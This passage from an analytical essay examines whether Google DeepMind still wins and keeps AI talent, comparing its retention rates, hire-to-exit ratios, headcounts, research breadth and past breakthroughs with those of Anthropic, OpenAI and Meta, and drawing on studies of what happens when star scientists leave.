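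Separating growth from loyalty requires an independent measure of how many people leave. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that 78% of the people DeepMind hired were still there two years later, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures are now old, and SignalFire took them from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update.

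Press accounts disagree about whom these rates cover. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says they cover employees hired over the previous two years, but two-year retention can only be measured for people hired at least two years earlier. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the period as 2021 to early 2023, which fits SignalFire's description. Almost everyone in the DeepMind group had therefore joined before the merger with Google Brain, when the lab was a different place to work.

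Anthropic's lead over DeepMind on this measure, which SignalFire calls "dominance" in a subheading, is also tiny, at two percentage points. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the group hired by then cannot have been much larger, and two points is about two people, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The 11-point gap between DeepMind and OpenAI is more likely to be real.

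If people leave at a steady rate, 78% retention over two years means a loss of about 12% a year. The table below applies the formula above to SignalFire's retention rates and Zeki's growth rates to estimate each lab's expected ratio.

| Lab | Two-year retention | Implied yearly loss | Yearly growth since 2022 | Estimated ratio | Zeki's reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 152% | 15 to 1 | 22 to 1 (2025) |
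| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 97% | 6 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 27% | 3 to 1 | about 2 to 1 (third quarter of 2026) |

These estimates are crude because SignalFire covers all employees and earlier years, while Zeki covers only technical staff. Still, their order is right and they are reasonably close to the reported ratios. Anthropic and DeepMind kept their recruits about equally well, but the difference in growth alone would give Anthropic a ratio roughly five times as high. Growth therefore probably explains most of the gap between 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, and a difference in loyalty can explain only a smaller part.

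Anthropic's growth is still relevant, since the company had to persuade all those people to join. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with an Anthropic recruiter, reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. An acceptance rate is in some ways a better test of winning talent than retention or growth, because it covers people who are choosing an employer at that moment. Google has not released an acceptance rate for DeepMind, so the two companies can't be compared on this measure.

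OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* reports SignalFire's ratios from August 2025: Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, OpenAI 2.18, Meta 2.07 and Google 1.17. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic in the same year is eight times as high. This may be partly because SignalFire counted all kinds of engineers, including those who build infrastructure and ordinary software. But a company that loses 11% of its staff a year and hires 2.68 people for each one lost grows by only about 18% a year. Anthropic was growing far faster, so Zeki's figure is easier to reconcile with what else is known about the company.

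Google's figure of 1.17 covers engineers across the whole company, so it is poor evidence about DeepMind. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) names Google among the companies that are best at keeping engineers, and suggests this is partly because a large company can move people between its businesses. An engineer who is bored with Search, for example, can move to Android or the video model Veo. Smaller labs have fewer such options. Internal moves also complicate any count of exits from DeepMind, because some people who leave the lab stay with Google or another Alphabet company.

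### The fall from 12 to 1 to 2 to 1

Zeki's trend follows one lab over time, which avoids the problem of comparing an old lab with young ones, but its starting point may be inflated. Zeki found a ratio of 12 to 1 in the quarter whose first month included the merger with Google Brain. Around then, Google Brain researchers' public profiles began to show a new employer, although they had not changed jobs. It is unclear whether Zeki excluded them from the arrivals. If it did not, the reorganisation explains part of the 12 to 1 ratio, and the later fall looks steeper than it was.

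A high ratio in 2023 is plausible even without the merger, because so few people used to leave. In Fortune (2026), Kahn recalls that DeepMind once bragged that nobody ever left. But ratios are unstable when departures are rare. A lab that hires 120 people in a quarter and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it loses 20, the ratio falls to 6 to 1, though ten extra resignations are a small change for a lab of several thousand people.

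Zeki compiled the series in August, so the data for its last quarter, the third of 2026, cover at most two months. Those months included Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job. A full year of data would better show where the ratio has settled.

Even if the 2 to 1 ratio of hires to exits is exactly right, it fits very different situations. At that ratio, a lab grows at the same rate as it loses people. If Google DeepMind was still growing by 27% a year, it was also losing 27% of its researchers a year, which would be alarming. By comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts the yearly loss of engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, at about 9%. If the lab was instead losing 12% a year, as its older retention rate implies, then its growth had slowed to 12%. Google can choose to hire fewer people, for instance to leave more money for chips,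 and a ratio that fell for that reason would be weak evidence that researchers had become less interested in working there.

Slower growth and a higher departure rate probably both contributed to the fall in the ratio of hires to departures. The growth rates are averages since 2022, so they may not show a recent slowdown, which is common in a lab that has already more than doubled in size. But if the departure rate had not risen, growth would have had to fall to an eleventh of its earlier rate for the ratio to drop from 12 to 2. If the lab lost 10% of its staff every year, that would mean it grew 110% in 2023, which is hard to believe of DeepMind unless the figures include the merger.

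Public data may also record departures to rivals late. Nolan's 2025 article mentions reports that Google DeepMind held some researchers to non-compete clauses, which barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months while Google kept paying them. A researcher who resigned under such a clause in autumn 2025 might not appear as an Anthropic employee until summer 2026. If resignations were rising over the period, Google's position in August 2026 was somewhat worse than Zeki's figures suggest.

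### DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe

The largest change Zeki found was in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where Google DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. "They had the crown in Europe forever," Hurd told Nolan. Zeki had not recorded so sharp a drop for any other major AI lab in any region, though only a lab that starts with a very large share can lose 30 percentage points.

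A lab's share of hires can fall even if it hires as many people as before. If DeepMind hired 490 people in a market of 1,000, its share would be 49%. If it hired another 490 when the market had grown to about 2,634, its share would be 18.6%. Steady hiring would explain that drop only if the market grew about 38% a year for three years.

Zeki puts annual growth in hiring across the sector at 23% since 2022. At that rate, 1,000 hires would become about 1,860 after three years, and DeepMind's 18.6% share would be roughly 346 people. That would mean DeepMind's hiring in the region fell by nearly 30%. But the 23% is a global figure, and hiring in Europe may have grown faster because other labs had so few people there in 2022. Mistral, a French lab that Zeki names with Anthropic as a main beneficiary of DeepMind's decline, was founded in 2023. DeepMind may well have hired fewer people in the region,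 but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Hurd's explanation for the decline differed slightly from his company's data. He mentioned Microsoft's and Meta's superintelligence groups first, with OpenAI and Anthropic "on the side". Either way, DeepMind used to be the obvious employer for ambitious AI researchers in London or Zurich who did not want to move to California. By 2026 they had several such options, so Google was bound to lose some share however well it treated its staff.

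Google has also been looking for people in new places, and opened a DeepMind research lab in Singapore in November 2025. It also has to compete there with companies that already recruit in Asia, where Zeki found that ByteDance (China), Sakana AI (Japan) and Sarvam AI (India) were gaining share.

### Where leavers went and what they worked on

Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share is surprising, since none of the four researchers whose departures made news in June 2026 went there. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left throughout that year, it lost one person to Anthropic for every eight it hired.

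Zeki's published figures do not show where the remaining 40% went, though some started companies. *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026) reports a count by Evertrace, a firm that tracks founders, of 112 former DeepMind employees who had launched a start-up since the second quarter of 2025. Seventy of these founders were in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom. Evertrace's count can't directly fill the gap in Zeki's figures, because a person who left DeepMind in 2019 and founded a company in 2026 would be in Evertrace's count but not among Zeki's recent leavers.

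Zeki's data on destinations also covers movement in only one direction. The latest figures for both directions are SignalFire's from 2025, when nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. The ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire thought some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was the fashionable new company, while DeepMind was larger and had many long-serving staff.

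The labs' difference in size could explain much of the imbalance. If DeepMind had ten times as many engineers as Anthropic, and an engineer at either lab had the same chance of moving to the other, ten would go to Anthropic for every one who went to DeepMind. Whether this applies depends on what SignalFire measured. It wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely" to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, which sounds like a rate already adjusted for size, but it called the DeepMind figure a ratio and gave no counts for either. Even if size explains the imbalance, the great majority of engineers who moved between DeepMind and Anthropic went to Anthropic, which had jobs for them. SignalFire's 2026 report does not update this figure or give retention by lab.

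The leavers' specialisms are more relevant to Gemini. Over the same twelve months, 19.2% of leavers specialised in large language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images, sound or video), compared with 15.6% of joiners. At two joiners per leaver, these shares imply a net gain of such specialists, although Nolan reports a net loss in those fields. For example, a lab that lost 100 people would lose about 19 of these specialists and gain about 31, leaving it with 12 more.

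The number of language-model specialists would fall only if the lab hired fewer than about 1.23 people for each one who left. The arithmetic is approximate because the 2 to 1 ratio comes from a single quarter, while the data on specialisms cover a year. But the ratio had been falling, so it was probably above 2 for much of that year, which would make the gain larger. Unless Zeki has unpublished counts that show a fall in their number, the "net loss" seems to mean that language-model specialists made up a smaller share of hires than of exits.

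This could still hurt Google, because a specialist who leaves after five years of training Gemini takes away more knowledge than a new one brings. Zeki counts the two equally in its percentages. By Zeki's measure, Google DeepMind also lost ground in computer vision but gained in robotics, embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) and machine learning for science. In some of these fields, it competes for people with the chipmaker Nvidia as much as with other labs. Part of the shift may be deliberate, since a company expanding in robotics would naturally hire a smaller proportion of language-model researchers.

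The gain in machine learning for science appears to conflict with a heading in Nolan's article that puts science teams among those losing ground. The text under that heading describes the break-up of the AlphaFold2 group, 13 of whose 29 authors have left. The lab seems to have gained scientists overall while losing many of its most famous ones. Meta has done worse at keeping a celebrated team together. According to TechRepublic, only three of the 14 authors on Meta's 2023 paper about its Llama language model still worked there, and the other 11 had left over a much shorter period than the AlphaFold2 authors.

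### New graduates

Albergotti argued that young recruits matter more than a few stars, but he gave no hiring figures. SignalFire's 2026 report, published the day before he interviewed Hassabis, includes figures on graduate hiring that offer his argument little support.

SignalFire found that entry-level hiring at the twelve large companies, which include Alphabet, was about 65% lower than in 2019, while hiring of engineers in general had fallen by only 11%. A year earlier, using a slightly different list of large companies, it had found that new graduates made up 7% of hires.

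The 2025 graduates of the twenty best American computer science programmes were 45% less likely to take a job at one of the twelve companies than graduates a few years earlier, and twice as likely to call themselves founders as the class of 2022. SignalFire thinks many are starting companies because they can't find an entry-level job. It attributes the shortage of these jobs partly to AI coding tools, because large companies have automated much of the routine work that new engineers used to do in their first year.

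None of this data measures doctoral students at Google DeepMind. SignalFire drew its list of programmes from an undergraduate ranking, and most of the jobs it counted are in ordinary software engineering. Demand for researchers has held up better. Since the release of ChatGPT, the share of engineers who are research engineers has grown by 28%, and the share who are AI and machine-learning engineers by 39%. Google could have cut its intake of young programmers by two-thirds while hiring as many new PhDs as before. It gave no number in its June statement about its top-level PhDs.

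The data are evidence against the general idea that technology companies value ten brilliant graduates above one proven person, because their hiring has moved steadily towards senior people who can work without much supervision. This may be a mistake. SignalFire warns that companies that stop training beginners may face a shortage of leaders in five to ten years, which is close to Albergotti's reasoning about where breakthroughs come from. But if Albergotti is right that graduates matter most, a large fall in graduate hiring at companies like Alphabet is a reason to worry about Google.

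In Google's favour, a company that hires fewer beginners can be choosier, and each opening now draws more applicants. But Zeki Data predicted in 2025 that smaller companies would find it easier to attract young talent, because large ones were using AI to screen applicants and would end up with people who were all alike. Testing Albergotti's claim properly would require knowing how many new PhDs from the leading machine-learning groups had offers from both Google DeepMind and a rival, and which they chose, but no lab has published that data.

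### What would count as a fair share

An equal split is the easiest standard for Google to meet. If Zeki calculated its regional shares from the hires of its ten companies, an equal share would be 10%, and Google DeepMind's 18.6% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa is almost double that. Hassabis could honestly have called this a fair share in June, though it would have been a large drop from 49%.

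If "fair" means in proportion to size, Google DeepMind has to grow at least as fast as the other labs combined. Over the whole period since 2022, it grew slightly faster, at 27% a year against 23% for the sector, although the figures may not be strictly comparable because the lab's is for headcount and the sector's is for hiring. By the summer of 2026, it probably no longer met this standard. Two hires for every departure means growth of only about 12% a year unless people were leaving faster than before, which would also be bad for the lab.

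Google's ratio of hires to exits and its share of European hiring have both fallen well below their past levels, even after generous allowance for the merger and market growth. Google did well on retention, keeping about as many of its recruits as Anthropic and more than OpenAI, but that comparison covers only people who had joined by early 2023.

Direct competition for the same people is the hardest standard for Google to meet. A ratio of nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour would not give Google a fair share by most definitions, though that figure was already a year old when Hassabis spoke. Google could respond by publishing how many people it has hired from Anthropic and OpenAI since then.

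## The size and breadth of Google's research staff, and whether it can replace leading people

A company that has been hiring for longer than its competitors can still employ the most researchers, even if it now loses most new recruits to them. So Hassabis could have been right about Google's research staff in June 2026 even if Google was no longer getting a fair share of new talent. But the labs don't publish how many researchers they employ, and estimates of their total staff vary a lot.

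### How many people each lab employs

Google gives no official headcount for Google DeepMind. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, other Alphabet companies formally employ the people who work for DeepMind's British subsidiary. The subsidiary's accounts therefore show what it paid for these staff, £1.01 billion in 2024, but not how many there were.

The most common press figure for Google DeepMind's headcount comes from an organisation chart, The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), which gave about 5,600 employees in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Woo's September update of the chart, also titled *Google DeepMind* (2025), still gave 5,600. That figure was probably out of date, because a lab growing by 27% a year, the average rate that Zeki found, would have added about 700 people in those six months. At that rate, Google DeepMind would have had about 7,500 employees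 by the Cannes interview.

*How many employees work at DeepMind?*, from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, gives a much lower number: 4,013 in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. Such firms rely largely on online profiles, and many of the lab's Californian staff probably list their employer simply as Google. In both series the lab has roughly doubled in size since the merger, but together they leave a range of about 4,000 to 7,500 people for June 2026.

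Anthropic's headcount is easier to establish because the company had to disclose it when it applied to list its shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. A steady growth rate between those dates would put the number at about 4,100 on the day Hassabis spoke. Palazzolo's *Anthropic* (2026) gives only around 3,000 for May, when the same rate would give nearly 3,700. Press counts of a company growing this fast tend to be low because they are often months old.

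OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023. If its total staff grew as fast as its research and engineering staff, at 97% a year, it had at least 4,200 by June 2026. The same method underestimates Anthropic's staff by about a quarter, so OpenAI may have had considerably more. CNBC reported that Meta's superintelligence group had just under 3,000 people after layoffs in October 2025.

| Lab | Estimated total staff, June 2026 |
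|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4,000 to 7,500 |
| OpenAI | 4,200 or more |
| Anthropic | about 4,100 |
| Meta's superintelligence group | about 3,000 (October 2025) |

Google DeepMind was therefore probably the largest in June, but only the higher estimates would justify "by far". Its lead had also shrunk quickly. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, still described OpenAI and Anthropic as "well behind" Google DeepMind in staff.

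### How many of them are researchers

Total staff is a poor measure of research staff, and here it understates Google's. Epoch AI warns that many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, while Google's existing sales force sells Gemini. Counting Google's AI researchers outside DeepMind, mostly in a separate division called Google Research, would increase its lead further.

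Judging roughly from job advertisements, research is a larger share of hiring at DeepMind than at Anthropic or OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up around 30% at both. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a similar analysis in the personal newsletter Lindsay's Newsletter, put research at 36% of DeepMind's openings and sales at 6%.

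If each lab's staff had the same mix of roles as its job advertisements, Google DeepMind would have had between 1,400 and 2,700 researchers in June, Anthropic about 500 and OpenAI about 300. These estimates surely exaggerate the gap, because advertisements show whom a lab wants to hire next. Sales grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, so its existing staff must include a larger share of researchers than its advertisements do. The newsletter's author may also have sorted the roles differently from Denain and Hutcheson. But more than a third of Anthropic's staff would have had to be researchers for it to match even the lowest estimate for Google DeepMind.

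Whether they did depends on who counts as a researcher. At Anthropic and OpenAI, many people with engineering titles design and run experiments, and a count that included them could easily pass a third. Zeki defines researchers broadly and must have the totals for each lab needed to answer this. Hassabis's "by far" looks right on a narrow definition. Google was probably still ahead on a broad one, but the size of its lead is unclear.

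Google's researchers have also worked together for longer than Anthropic's. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee at Anthropic has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Growth alone would produce that figure, since Anthropic's staff has been doubling roughly every eight months. A similar calculation for Google DeepMind, allowing for people who leave, gives a median of nearly two years. This longer time together helps when somebody has to take over a project at short notice. Anthropic's recruits aren't necessarily inexperienced, though, since many learned the work at Google.

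AI agents are making headcounts less informative for every lab. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If agents take over more of the routine experiments, a lab will gain less from having a thousand extra researchers and relatively more from having a few people with excellent judgment. This would weaken Hassabis's argument, because the people Google lost over the summer were mostly people with that kind of judgment.

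### The range of fields

Hassabis's claim is strongest on breadth. The table lists some of Google DeepMind's best-known work from 2025, with a comparable project from another organisation in each field.

| Field | Google DeepMind | Comparable work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemini 3 | OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude |
| Video generation | Veo 3 | OpenAI's Sora 2 |
| Virtual worlds that users can explore | Genie 3 | World Labs' Marble |
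| Robotics | Gemini Robotics | Nvidia's GR00T |
| Genomics | AlphaGenome | Arc Institute's Evo 2 |
| Weather forecasting | WeatherNext 2 | Microsoft's Aurora |
| Competition mathematics | Gemini Deep Think | An experimental OpenAI model |
| Discovery of new algorithms | AlphaEvolve | Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve |

Google DeepMind has a serious competitor in every row of the table, but the competitor usually differs from row to row. OpenAI appears three times and Anthropic once. The other rivals are a chipmaker, a software company, a non-profit institute and two start-ups. Meta, which is not in the table, probably comes closest to Google's range among the leading labs, with work on computer vision, robotics, chemistry and brain signals.

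Google kept up this range in 2026. In his published August message to staff, Pichai mentioned new robotics results, a cybersecurity model and more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, Google's family of models that anyone can run on their own computers. Google DeepMind staff also work on enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

A count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences would favour Google too, but it would be misleading because it would mostly show which companies still publish. OpenAI and Anthropic submit relatively little of their work to conferences, and Google DeepMind has restricted what its researchers may publish.

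OpenAI is broadening fastest, judging by job advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson found seven robotics roles there, compared with nine at DeepMind, where the descriptions pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. OpenAI also had 15 openings for a portable consumer device and 21 for its own chips, while DeepMind had two for smart glasses. Anthropic's openings concentrated on improving its existing products. Anthropic therefore does not come close to matching Google's breadth, but it has overtaken Google in language models without needing to.

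A company with a broad research staff can still fall behind in the field that turns out to matter most. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said Google had fallen behind because it failed to make AI coding a priority. One of them traced this to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding. The article also credits Google with a "vast research bench", which is compatible with the engineers' account, since they criticized Google's priorities and did not complain of a shortage of researchers.

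Breadth also has limited use in replacing a particular person. A researcher who works on weather forecasting can't simply take over the architecture of Gemini. But researchers move between fields more easily than their job titles suggest. Adler and Pritzel went from protein structures to coding and pretraining at Google, and did well enough that Anthropic wanted them. Google can fill gaps in its language-model teams with people from its science teams, but the science teams then lose them, and some will leave Google as Adler and Pritzel did.

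### Where the big breakthroughs came from

Hassabis's 90% claim to Albergotti covered the big breakthroughs of the last decade "that underpin the modern AI industry". The table is a test of this claim on twelve advances that many researchers would list. Google gets one point for each advance made there and half a point for each shared one.

| Advance | Year | Origin | Google's points |
|---|---|---|---|
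| AlexNet, a deep neural network for recognising images | 2012 | University of Toronto | 0 |
| Attention, a way for a network to focus on the relevant parts of its input | 2014 | Mainly the University of Montreal | 0 |
| Residual networks, a design that makes very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft | 0 |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | DeepMind | 1 |
| Sparse mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a large model works on each word | 2017 | Google Brain | 1 |
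| The Transformer | 2017 | Google | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences, now a standard step in training chatbots | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | ½ |
| The GPT series up to GPT-3 | 2018–20 | OpenAI | 0 |
| Modern diffusion models, the basis of most image generators | 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | 0 |
| AlphaFold2 | 2020 | DeepMind | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning | 2022 | Google Brain | 1 |
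| o1, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning | 2024 | OpenAI | 0 |

Google gets 5½ points out of 12, or 46%. This is a little unfair to Hassabis, who was talking about the last decade. Without the three advances from before 2016, Google's share rises to 61%. But he was also talking about breakthroughs that underpin the industry, and few commercial AI products depend directly on AlphaGo or AlphaFold2. Leaving those two out as well lowers the share to 50%. There is a case for keeping AlphaGo, because it showed what reinforcement learning could do and reasoning models like o1 owe something to it.

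A longer list helps Google, because Google has produced so many important papers. If five more Google advances were added to the nine since 2016, and none from anyone else, Google's share would be 75%. Those five could be the language model BERT, the game-playing program AlphaZero, the speech generator WaveNet, the Vision Transformer for images, and Chinchilla, a study of how much data a model of a given size needs. Giving the Transformer extra weight would also raise Google's share, but with the original nine advances, it would have to count 27 times as much as each of the others to bring Google to 90%.

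Google is probably the largest single source of the ideas behind modern AI, accounting for roughly half to three-quarters of them on most reasonable lists. The share reaches 90% only on a list chosen to favour Google. Each lab's contributions are also hard to separate. The Transformer relies on attention, which came from Montreal, and on residual connections, which came from Microsoft. OpenAI then built GPT on the Transformer. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote the AlexNet paper, joined Google in 2013 when it bought their start-up. Sutskever left two years later to co-found OpenAI.

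The history is even weaker evidence of which researchers Google still had in June 2026. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023. Shazeer is the only one known to have gone back, and he had just left again. He was also first author of the 2017 paper on sparse mixture of experts. Of his better-known co-authors on that paper, Hinton left Google in 2023, and Jeff Dean and Quoc Le left six weeks after the Cannes interview. Of the six people who wrote the paper on human preferences, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown went on to co-found Anthropic, and Jan Leike also joined it.

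Some of the people behind the breakthroughs remain at Google. Pichai credited Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, with leading work on WaveNet and DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. More than half of the AlphaFold2 authors had also stayed.

### What happens when a star leaves

It's hard to measure how much a laboratory loses when a leading scientist leaves, because leading scientists often leave places that are already in trouble. If the work then gets worse, the existing trouble may have caused both the departure and the decline. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying scientists who died suddenly.

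They started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the relevant workforce. From these they picked 112 who had died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still doing research. They then followed the dead scientists' co-authors at American medical schools, about 47 for each scientist and 5,267 pairs in all. For comparison, they matched each co-author with a scientist who had a similar record and whose own elite collaborator was still alive.

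After a star died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. For 47 co-authors, that equals the work of two to four people, in addition to the star's own. This is a small loss for a lab with well over a thousand researchers, which supports the Google spokesperson's statement that a handful of exits would not change the company's course.

The pattern of losses is less reassuring for Google. Output fell most among co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, and among those whose star was very highly cited. It fell only slightly more among close and recent collaborators, and that difference could be due to chance. Co-authors of stars with good connections to research funders did no worse than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas, and that missing skills or contacts could not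 explain the result. If that holds for AI, Google could fill Shazeer's post with a capable engineer and still lose what he contributed to Gemini's design.

The effect may be larger in an AI lab. The co-authors were professors with their own laboratories who could turn to other projects, whereas hundreds of people at Google depend on the same few decisions about one model. The study also left out students and junior researchers, who may rely on a star more than established professors do. Finally, the scientists in the study died, but Shazeer went to a competitor, so Google falls behind by whatever he adds at OpenAI as well as by what it lost.

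Google also has some protection that a university department lacks when a leading researcher leaves. It keeps the code, the records of past experiments and the people Shazeer trained, and it can give his colleagues more chips. These help more with projects he had already begun than with choosing what to try next.

Losing a star can even benefit a field in the long run. Two of the three economists later studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died prematurely. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards. But other scientists, many of them new to the field, gradually published roughly 8% more on average, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The most likely explanation is that outsiders stay away while a star dominates the field because they expect to have trouble getting their ideas accepted.

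Something similar could happen at Google DeepMind. The leaders of Gemini decide which designs get a large training run, so a young researcher with a rival idea may have a better chance once one of them has left. The study is probably the best evidence for Albergotti's argument about young graduates. But the newcomers in the study could come from any institution and still benefit their field. Google gains only if they work there, and those with new ideas about language models might just as well be at Anthropic. The improvement also took years to build up, while AI labs release major models every few months.

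The third study, *Can They Take It with Them?* (2008) by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It measured performance by an annual ranking in which large investors voted for the best analysts. Analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and were still doing worse five years later. Much of their apparent talent had come from their old firm's colleagues, systems and reputation.

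This suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may get less from their new recruits than Google did, but the fall depended on how and where the analysts moved. Those who went to a firm of similar quality recovered after about two years, while those who went to a better one or took teammates with them showed no significant fall.

Google's losses in 2026 look a lot like the exceptions. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all went to Anthropic within days of one another. Dean left with three colleagues, including Sanjay Ghemawat, who had worked with him for more than two decades. Shazeer seems to have gone to OpenAI alone, but it had stronger language models than Google at the time and plenty of chips. Stock analysts are a distant comparison, since they work in small teams and their rankings partly reflect how well clients know them. An AI researcher's results depend heavily on computing power, which makes the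 quality of the new employer even more important, and both OpenAI and Anthropic could offer what these people needed.

All three studies mostly concern stars who left one at a time. A large staff copes well with that, because the remaining leaders can divide up the work while somebody else learns the job. It's much harder when several people leave the same leadership team, as Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals did at Gemini, because each would have been an obvious person to cover for the other two.

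Kavukcuoglu is the best example of Google's depth. When Hassabis gave up the daily running of the lab, he was succeeded by Kavukcuoglu, who had started its deep learning team and was already its chief technology officer. Few companies could have filled such a post from inside on the same day. But in his message announcing the change, Pichai did not name anyone to take over the technical work that Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had done on Gemini.

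## What current and former staff say about leaving and staying

Noam Shazeer and John Jumper have said very little about why they left Google. Shazeer wrote in a post quoted by Quartz (2026) that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's "exceptional team". Jumper planned to take time to recharge before starting at Anthropic, according to Constantin. Kahn noted on 23 June that neither had given a reason, and Fortune's long August articles about the departures still included no explanation from either man. Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from less famous colleagues, many of them anonymous.

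Most of the anonymous testimony comes from three articles. Axios reporters talked to half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, published in July. Nolan interviewed three current employees and one former employee for Fortune's 10 August article, and three current and two former employees for its 27 August article. Some people may have spoken for more than one article, so the total is between 6 and 15, less than half a percent of the lab's staff.

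These people are probably unhappier than their colleagues. Reporters were looking for an explanation of the departures, and a contented engineer has little reason to risk a job by talking to them. Most of the people who published signed explanations had already left. But some critics may be keeping quiet. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC she is in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She also said that colleagues feared reprisals. A Google spokesperson replied that the company has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation.

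The interviews can't show how common each motive is. They are more useful for working out which motives would lead someone to join a competitor and which ones Google could address.

### Pre-IPO equity and cash offers

OpenAI and Anthropic could offer recruits pre-IPO equity, meaning shares in a company not yet listed on a stock exchange. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one employee told Nolan. Others described engineers racing to join the labs before they went public. Google's researchers are well paid, but Kahn distinguishes being "merely rich" from the generational wealth that a successful listing could bring.

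Alphabet shares may not match pre-IPO shares with the same value on paper, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Alphabet and a private lab each offer a researcher a four-year grant of shares worth $4 million at today's price. Alphabet is already one of the most valuable companies in the world, so assume its shares rise by only 20%, making the grant worth $4.8 million. The private lab's shares could do much better or much worse.

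| What happens to the lab's shares (invented) | Probability | Lab grant after four years | Alphabet grant after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They rise fivefold | 25% | $20 million | $4.8 million |
| They stay the same | 35% | $4 million | $4.8 million |
| They lose three-quarters of their value | 40% | $1 million | $4.8 million |
| Average, weighted by probability | | $6.8 million | $4.8 million |

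The lab's offer is worth about 42% more on average, even though the researcher would do better at Google three times out of four. Google could match that average by raising its grant to about $5.7 million. To give the researcher a realistic chance of $20 million, it would have to grant nearly $17 million, more than four times its original offer. Someone who already has tens of millions can easily afford the risk of taking the lab's offer, so pre-IPO shares may appeal most to the senior people Google is keenest to keep.

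The example assumes that the lab's shares are worth more than their paper value. They may be, because a private company often bases that value on its last funding round, which can be months old. If the business has grown quickly since then, new recruits get shares at an outdated price. After a listing, trading updates the price every day, which is a good reason to join before then. But private shares are hard to sell, and by 2026 both labs were already so valuable that a fivefold rise was much less likely than it had been for people who joined in 2023.

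Asked about the departures, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly moved between technology companies and that Google focused on attracting those aligned with DeepMind's mission. That is consistent both with pre-IPO shares attracting researchers and with Kahn's doubt that money motivated Jumper, since a researcher can want both the shares and the better scientific opportunity.

Meta and Microsoft are already listed, so they have to compete in other ways. Staff told Nolan for the 27 August article that both were poaching aggressively with cash-heavy offers. Google should find this the easiest complaint to deal with, because it has plenty of cash too. One engineer said Google had improved pay for some researchers when Meta was making aggressive counteroffers. Meta still took about a fifth of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August, so either Google decided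 some of them cost too much or they wanted something besides money.

### Retention stock, non-competes and chips

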